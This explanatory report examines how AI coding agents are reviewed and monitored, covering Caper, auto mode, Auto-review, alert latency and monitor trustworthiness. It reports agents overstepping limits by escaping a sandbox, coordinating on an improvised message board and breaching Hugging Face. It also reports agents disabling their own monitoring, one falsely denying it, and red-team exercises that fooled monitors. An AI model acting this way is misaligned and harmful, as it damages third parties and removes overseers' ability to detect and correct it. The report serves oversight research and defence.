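The comparison with no approval is imperfect because those agents ran in a different program from Claude Code. The last two rows give a fairer comparison, since only the approval step differed. Wu and colleagues developed Caper, which runs each command in an isolated environment before deciding whether to approve it. Caper records what the command changed and what it tried to send, and gives this record to an AI reviewer along with the user's task. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

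The reviewer also raised fewer false alarms when it knew a command's effects. Wu and colleagues made a harmless version of each hidden-harm task, with the same request and the same command. In a separate version of Caper outside Claude Code, the reviewer blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks without a record of effects and in 1.0% with one. Without the record, it couldn't tell the two versions apart, so it could catch more harm only by blocking more harmless work.

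Wu and colleagues designed the hidden-harm tasks and ran each system only once per task, so Caper's advantage may be smaller elsewhere. Caper can't take back a message that has left the computer, so it blocks network access while it tries out a command. This makes it less useful for tasks that depend on outside services. For changes to local files, though, the results suggest that an organisation would gain more from showing the reviewer a command's effects than from making the reviewer stricter.

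### Later results for auto mode

Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, its miss rate on made-up attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of these attacks, but the reviewer also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. A researcher later defeated the check in small trials.

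The 720 attempts also provide little evidence about how well the reviewer works, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. The same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, when the models ran in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve action after action. But Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of the injection results, and doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious software package that a project's instructions tell the agent to run. Wu and colleagues found the same weakness with their hidden-harm tasks. Willison would instead run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which means going back to a limit.

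### OpenAI puts the sandbox first

Auto-review, which OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026, depends more heavily on a limit, the sandbox, because its reviewer mainly judges requests to leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

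| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| What goes to the reviewer | Most shell commands and network requests | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other actions that would need a person's approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, most tool calls, project instructions and selected facts | User's messages, agent's visible comments, relevant tool calls and their output |
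| After repeated refusals | A person decides after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's current turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Misses on overeager actions | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of made-up cases |

The miss rates in the last row don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because the companies used different cases. Made-up cases may also be easier to recognise than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since users approve dangerous requests too.

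An action that runs inside the sandbox without being examined by Auto-review can do only what the sandbox allows. In auto mode without a sandbox, an action that the reviewer wrongly approves can affect anything the user's account can reach. But Auto-review doesn't protect the files inside the sandbox. In their paper on Caper, Wu and colleagues point out that most of the harms in their tasks would never reach OpenAI's reviewer, because the agent could cause them without leaving the project folder.

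OpenAI also made the opposite choice about what the reviewer can see. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads tool output and can look things up itself, although it rarely does. It could therefore find out which branches call 7 would delete. The disadvantage is that it may read planted instructions and the agent's own account of what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and that it can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

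In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access and no reviewer. Together, Auto-review and its sandbox stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The gap between the two companies' products is weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because the Claude models resisted nearly all of the attacks without a reviewer. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

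OpenAI's reviewer also has to decide what the user meant, because it can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. If it refuses, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Limiting the approval to one action avoids one of the errors Anthropic found, which was treating one approval as a general permission.

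OpenAI has since extended the idea beyond coding. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check on the actions of the company's always-on personal agents. OpenAI also revised a review check for its coding agents in October after two internal incidents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises organisations to adjust the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient. For example, they can give the agent access to one more folder or allow one specific test command.

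The sandbox and Auto-review don't protect users who turn them off. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when Codex had full access, without either protection, and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

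## Does an alert stop the agent in time?

An agent keeps working while an after-the-fact monitor reviews its actions and staff then respond to any alert. On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about the company's own AI agents. Staff began to stop them five and a half hours later.

### Five delays between an action and a stop

After a dangerous action begins, five things have to happen before the agent stops:

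- **Detection:** the monitor flags the action.
- **Notification:** the alert reaches a person who can respond.
- **Interpretation:** that person works out what happened and which agent did it.
- **Authority:** someone entitled to stop the agent decides to do so.
- **Shutdown:** the agent stops.

Each step takes time, and monitoring prevents the harm only if

detection + notification + interpretation + authority + shutdown < time until the damage is irreversible

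with both sides measured from the start of the action. Suppose an agent marks a company's backups for deletion, and the storage service erases them for good an hour later. The monitor flags the action after 5 minutes, and the alert reaches an engineer 5 minutes after that. The engineer needs 20 minutes to understand it and 15 more to get a manager's consent, and the shutdown takes one minute. The total is 46 minutes, so the backups survive. If the engineer is asleep and sees the alert 20 minutes later, the total is 66 minutes and the backups are gone. A monitor that was twice as fast would save two and a half minutes, while letting the engineer stop the agent without asking would save 15.

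The typical delay can also be short even when some alerts come too late. If a monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions, but one alert in five arrives when nobody is on duty and comes too late to stop the action, staff can stop at most 72% of dangerous actions in time (0.9 × 0.8).

An organisation can also lengthen the time before damage becomes irreversible. If the storage service kept deleted backups for a week, even a slow response would be soon enough. A sandbox may give staff days to notice an escape attempt, even if the agent eventually gets out. But when an agent sends out a password, the damage is irreversible almost immediately, so only a limit or a blocking monitor can prevent it.

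### OpenAI's monitoring in March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. An AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9% of the agents' traffic, including their tool calls and written reasoning, after the agents had acted. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, shorter delays could eventually let the monitor check actions before they run.

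Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of agent sessions. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, few enough for people to look into each one. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real session reached the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is reassuring but not a hard test, because employees can report only what they notice, and it doesn't provide a miss rate.

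If the review starts only when a session ends, even a 30-minute response comes late for an agent that works for days. The 99.9% figure was a share of coding traffic, which did not include the agents that caused OpenAI's most serious incident.

### Warnings from May to July

Those agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes with no direct internet access and intended each agent to work alone, but the agents shared one internal service, which supplied software packages.

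OpenAI's technical report traces the incident to training runs in the spring. On May 12, an agent left a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, turning the service into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also used it to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.

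Someone at OpenAI had therefore detected the problem more than six weeks before the agents broke into another company. But the leaders who handled the later security response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, concludes that the team decided not to halt the work or pass the information up. OpenAI's account shows that the information did not reach those leaders, but it doesn't show whether anyone made a deliberate decision or the team just didn't see why the information mattered.

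On June 27, a security monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The alert reached the responders, who identified the source of the activity but judged that it could continue. OpenAI does not explain why. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so the responders may have mistaken signs of an attack for a normal part of the test. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts this alert among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

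Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. An alert the next day led responders to discover that agents had obtained administrator rights over it on June 26, the day before the network scan. This time OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route they had used and built a replacement. The rebuild also erased the message board.

A pause gives people time to understand a problem, but OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on July 7, before its response leaders had understood this one. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The responders had repaired the flaw they knew about, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for another.

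### The breach that OpenAI did not see

The agents suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held material about their test. On July 10, they found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. On July 11, they got into the company's own servers, and by July 13 they had run programs on 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI did not detect any of this while it was happening. Hugging Face did, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

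METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, later examined what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most were instances of an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

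The agents spread discoveries faster than a person could investigate them. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. On July 11, after one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. If responders had stopped only the agent that triggered an alert, the others would still have had everything it had found. Responders would have had to stop every run that shared the board to contain a group like this.

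The attack also slowed when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on July 12, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. They think an outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The agents stopped a week before OpenAI's alert, so this isn't evidence that oversight worked, and the damage might have been greater if they had kept running.

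### Five and a half hours on July 19

Hugging Face had shut the agents out, but ExploitGym continued to run at OpenAI, and agents turned to the company's own systems. The technical report gives exact times for July 19, in UTC:

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity | |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen credentials and read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
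| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |

The alert came before all of these harms, so a stop within two and a half hours could have prevented them. OpenAI doesn't say when a person first read the alert, how long it took to trace it to ExploitGym, or who decided to stop the runs, so we can't tell which of the later delays was longest. The stolen secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a slow response can also put the monitoring itself at risk.

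Responders had more to do after stopping the runs. In the first hours of July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI reported that all work involving the experimental model's family had been shut down by July 23, but then found another version and shut it down on July 29. Access can also outlast the agent that obtained it. On July 19, one group of agents regained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left behind.

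### The monitors that were not running

The alerts of June 27 and July 19 came from tools that monitor networks and accounts. These tools can detect an unusual connection but don't show what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI had other monitors that could have shown this, but did not use them on these tests.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), chain-of-thought monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, covered many important training runs and most internal coding work but not these tests. The tests also ran without auto-review and without the filters that stop customers from using OpenAI's models for dangerous hacking.

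OpenAI had a good reason to leave out the filters. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and a filter that blocked hacking would have spoiled the result. This doesn't explain the absence of chain-of-thought monitoring, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person need not change how the agent performs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes that absence to the company's focus on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the highest risk. The gap in coverage thus arose because OpenAI misjudged where the danger was.

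A monitor would have found many warning signs in the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside its task. Others declined to take part because they recognised what the group was doing. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran Auto-review on a set of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

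### Would today's monitors have given a day's warning?

OpenAI also makes the stronger claim that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems."

OpenAI's claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned and how long they took. They regained internet access at 00:06 on July 8, and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came more than three days later, at 04:38 on July 11. But OpenAI doesn't say when the page would have come. At 08:30 on July 9, about 44 hours before the Hugging Face leak, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. A page 30 hours before the leak would fit OpenAI's claim but would have come too late for that customer.

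The test may also have favoured the monitor. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor's recall (the share of bad behaviour it catches) on the types of behaviour seen in this incident. The company does not say whether the system behind the "more than a day" claim includes these improvements. If it does, the test shows only that the monitor can recognise an incident its developers had already studied. Anthropic's test of its fast filter had the same problem.

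Better evidence would come from running the pre-July version of the monitor, or from testing the monitor on an incident its developers had never seen. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company was testing its monitoring on simulated attacks as well as recorded incidents, auditing current traffic, and having testers try to defeat the system.

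OpenAI's claim also leaves out false alarms. The monitor would have watched tens of thousands of agents whose assigned work was hacking, so harmless and harmful behaviour would have been hard to tell apart. Suppose there were 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly paged staff for 1% of them. The security team would have had to find the real warning among 200 false pages.

Most importantly, a page doesn't stop the agent by itself. Responders received one on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. OpenAI can test its monitor on old transcripts, but that doesn't show what staff would have done with the alert. The claim is reasonable evidence that OpenAI could have detected the July activity earlier, but weak evidence that it would have stopped it.

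Fortune (2026) also cautions more generally that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. The agents in this incident mostly did not hide their intentions, so the incident can't show how well the monitor would work if they had.

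### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues provide the main independent check on OpenAI's account of the agents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They estimate that this covered just over 90% of what agents did on the board between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI paid them nothing but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

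The investigators had limited access in the areas that matter most for oversight. OpenAI set the period for the investigation at June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. That leaves out the signs in May and the slow response on July 19. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies, and the investigators did not see the company's technical report before it came out. They therefore neither confirm nor contradict the "more than a day" claim. The public information about how staff handled the warnings comes from OpenAI, and the accounts by Sabin and Mowshowitz draw on its report.

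Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. The three people checked samples, found errors, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. The broad picture of collaboration is probably right because it rests on many messages, but individual episodes are less certain.

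The two accounts also differ on how reliable the records are. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they had, all of them apparently small experiments by the agents. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received, but we can't tell from either account whether they do.

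OpenAI's technical report says that some of the early signs "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account OpenAI published the same day says they "should have". In the shorter account, OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in responding to early warnings and passing them on contributed to the incident.

### Pause unless the alarm is false

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. The most serious alerts, such as one about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Under a rule OpenAI introduced in August 2026, it expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

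On June 27, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a run pauses if responders are unsure about an alert. The responders that day could not have shown that the alert was false, because agents were scanning the network. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI doesn't say whether an alert about a network scan would qualify.

On July 19, the rule could have led to a pause well before the first damage in the table. Even if the alert had taken 30 minutes to reach the teams and they had used their full 30 minutes, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before that damage. But to pause the right activity, the teams would have needed to know that ExploitGym was the source of the strange account activity. The rule also may not have covered this alert, which came from a security tool, because OpenAI describes the rule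 as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring.

An hour would have been too long on July 11. Agents obtained the first credentials from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 and had shared them on the message board within 26 minutes, by 05:04. A response that began with the theft would have come too late, even if everyone had met their deadlines. The rule would have helped only if the monitor had raised a severe alert earlier, such as when the agents first got out of the sandbox.

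The two half-hours also don't include the time before the monitor detects a problem. OpenAI has tried to shorten that delay by monitoring in layers. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, then pass possible problems to AI reviewers, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions more thoroughly. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, which closes the gap that left ExploitGym uncovered. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

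Monitoring doesn't replace limits under this rule, because an alert triggers a pause, which is itself a limit. The agents can work freely until an alert, and then they stay paused unless someone can justify letting them resume. This disrupts work less than keeping every agent under tight restrictions, but each severe false alarm that staff can't quickly explain still stops useful work. If such alarms became frequent, responders would be under pressure to dismiss them, and the standard of "conclusively" false would be hard to maintain.

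### Stopping without waiting for a person

The rule still relies on people to answer the page, judge the alert correctly and order the pause. OpenAI is building a system that would end a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. That would work if an engineer were asleep, but it would not have changed the outcome on June 27, when staff responded and chose to let the run continue.

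OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Nobody would need to be notified, interpret the alert or authorize the shutdown, so the only delay would be the time needed to detect the danger and stop the agent. However, false alarms would also stop work before anyone could overrule them. A temporary pause is easier to justify than a permanent shutdown, because a mistaken pause only delays the work until someone restarts it.

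The last step, stopping the agent, is already fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds, about 1% of the hour that the two half-hour periods allow. It is also designed to stop the models' output if it breaks down, so that they don't keep working unsupervised.

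Control Room addresses one of the problems OpenAI had in July, when it was still finding versions of the model to shut down ten days after the alert. But halting a model's output does not cancel a stolen password, delete an account the agent created or end a program it started on someone else's computer. Responders still have to find and disable these before restarting the agents.

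## Can the monitor itself be trusted?

OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown would let an AI monitor end an agent's run before any person had checked the monitor's judgment. An organisation that relies on a monitor this much needs to know that the monitor can recognise harm, that it won't share the agent's errors or side with the agent, and that the agent can't disable or change it.

### A weaker model or an equal one

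In trusted monitoring, a model that its developers believe won't work against them checks the actions of a stronger model that they trust less. Developers often trust the weaker model more because it is less able to plan and conceal a deception. People may also have used it for longer, and so know more about how it behaves. But it may not understand what the stronger model is doing. For example, it might understand every line of a change to a login page without noticing that the change lets unauthorized users in.

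A monitor as strong as the agent has a better chance of noticing problems. But if it is the same model, or one with similar training, it may have the same faults. If the agent interprets "clean up the old branches" to include colleagues' branches, the monitor may do the same and approve call 7. If the agent were misaligned, the monitor might share its aims and let harmful actions through on purpose.

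Companies have chosen different kinds of models as monitors. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor its staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. OpenAI's monitor in March ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its newest models at the time.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which agents worked on an assigned task while also pursuing a second one. Another model monitored their actions and had to flag the second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A company that upgrades its agents but keeps the old monitor may therefore lose protection, so it needs to retest the monitor after each upgrade.

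### From a score to a person

In the basic arrangement, the trusted model scores actions by how suspicious they look, and people review only the highest-scoring ones because they don't have time for the rest. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies do this for the agents their own staff use, after the agents have acted.

Anthropic had two such monitors in April. The first read everything agents wrote with extended reasoning in the company's most common agent software. The second also read the conversation leading up to each response. It covered everything the first flagged and a quarter of the exchanges in which those agents used a tool.

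The second monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, and a further automatic stage discarded 95% of those flags. At these rates, 100,000 exchanges would produce about 1,000 flags, of which about 50 would remain. Researchers reviewed around 50 agent sessions a week from the two monitors together.

Each stage reduces how much people have to review but can also discard a real warning. To test this, Anthropic mixed five records of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and four got through the automatic stage. Five is too few to give a reliable rate, and Anthropic regularly changes the filters in this stage without measuring how much they still catch. In real use, the monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the later stage didn't pass them on. Anthropic thinks this was because that stage focuses on the most dangerous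 kinds of behaviour. Overseers may therefore learn of fewer incidents than a monitor's detection rate suggests.

People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks of training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. In some cases, human reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

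### Testing a monitor against an opponent

AI control researchers study how to use AI models safely even if the models are working against their overseers. Their general lesson is to test a monitor against an agent that is trying to get past it, because a monitor's average accuracy can overstate the protection it provides.

Anthropic's own results show how large the difference can be. The table gives detection rates for the monitor that reads whole conversations. The METR attacks come from a three-week exercise in which a METR employee looked for weaknesses in the system.

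| Test | Detected |
| :-- | :-- |
| Made-up records of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Agents pursuing a hidden second task, with written reasoning | 97% |
| METR exercise: attacks devised by an AI model | 14 of 15 |
| METR exercise: strategies a person devised with moderate effort | 7.5 of 10 |
| METR exercise: the best strategy a person devised | About 0% |

Anthropic still considers the monitor's detection rate "likely high", because it doubts that current models would find and use the best strategy themselves. The third row partly supports this view, since the AI model failed in most cases even though it received varying amounts of detail about that strategy. Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, and they didn't mention the gaps that most concerned Anthropic.

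This protection works partly because of what the agent doesn't know. Anthropic acknowledges relying to a significant extent on "security by obscurity", and it withholds details of the weaknesses to keep them out of future models' training data. It also concedes that its safeguards would work less well against a model that a knowledgeable person had deliberately corrupted, though it considers such corruption very unlikely. By contrast, a fixed limit such as a well-built sandbox should hold even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

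Anthropic also expects that a misaligned model would usually give the monitor more than one chance to catch it. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities to do harm and takes each one with probability *p*. The chance that it acts exactly once is

n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

which is highest when p = 1/n. If *n* is large, the model then has a 36.8% chance of never acting, a 36.8% chance of acting once, and a 26.4% chance of acting at least twice. Anthropic adds the first and last figures and concludes that even this model would probably (63%) either never attack or attack at least twice.

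This is correct, but a model that never attacks doesn't need to be caught. Of the models that attack at all, only about 42% (26.4/63.2) would attack again, and the share is higher for models that attack more often. A second chance to catch the model also helps only if the first attack did no permanent damage, so Anthropic describes this monitoring as a defence against threats from which it can recover. And a monitor that missed the first attack because of a blind spot may miss the second too.

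### Checking that the monitor is independent

Blind spots also limit the value of a second monitor. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous actions will get past both. If they always miss the same actions, 10% will get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing. An organisation can measure the overlap by testing both monitors on the same dangerous actions and counting how many get past both.

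Human and automatic checks can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, testers did worst on the commands that the automatic reviewer missed.

A monitor might also ignore harm deliberately. Anthropic uses Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models, so it looked for signs of collusion, in which one model helps another hide misbehaviour. Researchers spent tens of hours reading records from important parts of this system. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by searching for particular text, or in other ways that didn't depend on a model's score, because a colluding monitor would give the worst records low scores and anyone who read only high-scoring records would miss them. The researchers found few cases where a monitor had missed something important, and no sign that a model had tampered with scores.

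Anthropic also tested whether a model would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. But it ran only a few scenarios, written by an AI model and probably not very realistic. Opus 4.6 did most of the grading, so the result depends largely on one Claude model's judgement of another.

These checks are fair evidence against widespread collusion, but they reveal less about shared blind spots, which can occur without any intent. A monitor from another developer would probably share fewer of them, but using one could give a competitor access to confidential work. Random checks by people are an easier safeguard, although they are unlikely to catch a very rare problem.

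### What the agent's reasoning adds

The same command can come from a mistaken, overeager or hostile agent, and the agent's written reasoning may show which it is. If the agent wrote before call 7 that some branches might belong to colleagues but that it would delete them anyway, that reasoning would give a monitor much more information than the command.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the monitor caught 94% of attempts at a hidden second task when the agent had not used extended reasoning, and 97% when it had. That halves the miss rate, from 6% to 3%. Some of the difference may be because agents behave differently when they reason at length.

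The broadest outside assessment is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

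METR bases this partly on how the models are built. None of the four companies' most capable models could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. METR also tested models without written reasoning on four benchmarks, and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning can be. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained the models to make their reasoning look legible. If they had, the reasoning's readability would be weaker evidence that it shows what the model is doing.

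A model that has to write down its plan might still learn to describe it misleadingly, and training can encourage this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and whatever behaviour earned a high score is strengthened. If the grader also reads the model's reasoning and takes off points when it mentions cheating, the model can raise its score either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. In the second case, the misbehaviour continues but the monitor loses its best evidence of it.

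Companies therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the grading, but they have made mistakes. Anthropic found that several software errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the reasoning. In April 2026, it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and added safeguards against this. OpenAI also graded reasoning by accident while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful to monitors, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough training pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less informative.

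A developer can create the same problem by penalising a model in training whenever a monitor raises an alarm. When Anthropic added a monitor for escape attempts to its training environments in the summer of 2026, it adapted the monitor so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

Much now depends on keeping models' written reasoning informative. OpenAI has been putting significantly more computing power into monitoring it since the Hugging Face incident. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relies heavily on the claim that its models are poor at acting covertly. The evidence is that the models do badly at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. Its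 arguments pointed to a "very low" risk from misalignment, but it settled on "low" because of the uncertainty.

Mowshowitz agrees that the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now. But the evidence comes from tests, and a model with such abilities might recognise a test and hide them. Mowshowitz also asks what happens when nobody is monitoring the reasoning. Anthropic had this gap because it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation records. It did not discover three cases of models getting into real computer systems until OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted an investigation.

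### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

METR found that monitoring at the four companies had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied, and agents or people could disable or fool the monitoring systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that the Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents tried to hide what they had done.

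METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. Agents were still much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at software engineering. METR expected harder-to-stop rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its judgment about large deployments applied only to the models of early 2026.

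METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic also tested whether the monitors could be disabled. The METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled them with modest effort. METR still believes that this would be very hard for current models, because they have to do most of their planning in reasoning that the monitors read. The researcher planned in private notes, which the monitors would have flagged almost immediately if they had been able to read them. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses from the exercise, and says that none were as severe as those it already knew about.

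This argument applies to an agent that has to work out how to defeat its monitor. But an agent may already have permission to change the monitor and do so as part of an ordinary job. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. On October 3, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

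Both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), both cases arose in internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider them its most severe cases. Auto mode's reviewer made a similar error when it read too much consent into users' requests.

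OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation", but it has suggested two possible ones. The first is what it calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes ahead with its task and the monitoring happens to be in the way. The second is that its models may tend to evade monitoring designed to detect misalignment, and OpenAI is developing tests for that tendency.

One useful test would give agents many similar jobs in which the obstacle is sometimes a monitor and sometimes an ordinary part of the program. Removing monitors more often would suggest that the agents were trying to avoid oversight, while over-persistence would be the likelier explanation if they removed both equally often. The false denial is harder to explain as persistence, although an agent might misreport its work by mistake or to make the job look complete.

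Whichever explanation is right, an organisation can prevent such cases with a limit. The agent's account should have no permission to change the monitor, its alerts or its logs, and any such change should need approval from someone outside the task. The agent that fixes the login page, for example, needs to edit the login code but not the alert settings. Anthropic also automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, which could catch an agent's attempt to remove a monitor.

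The organisation also needs a way to notice when a monitor has stopped working, because an absence of alerts could mean that the monitor is disabled or that there was nothing to report. The organisation can regularly send a harmless test action that should trigger an alert, and investigate if none arrives. The October denial shows why it should not rely on asking the agent.

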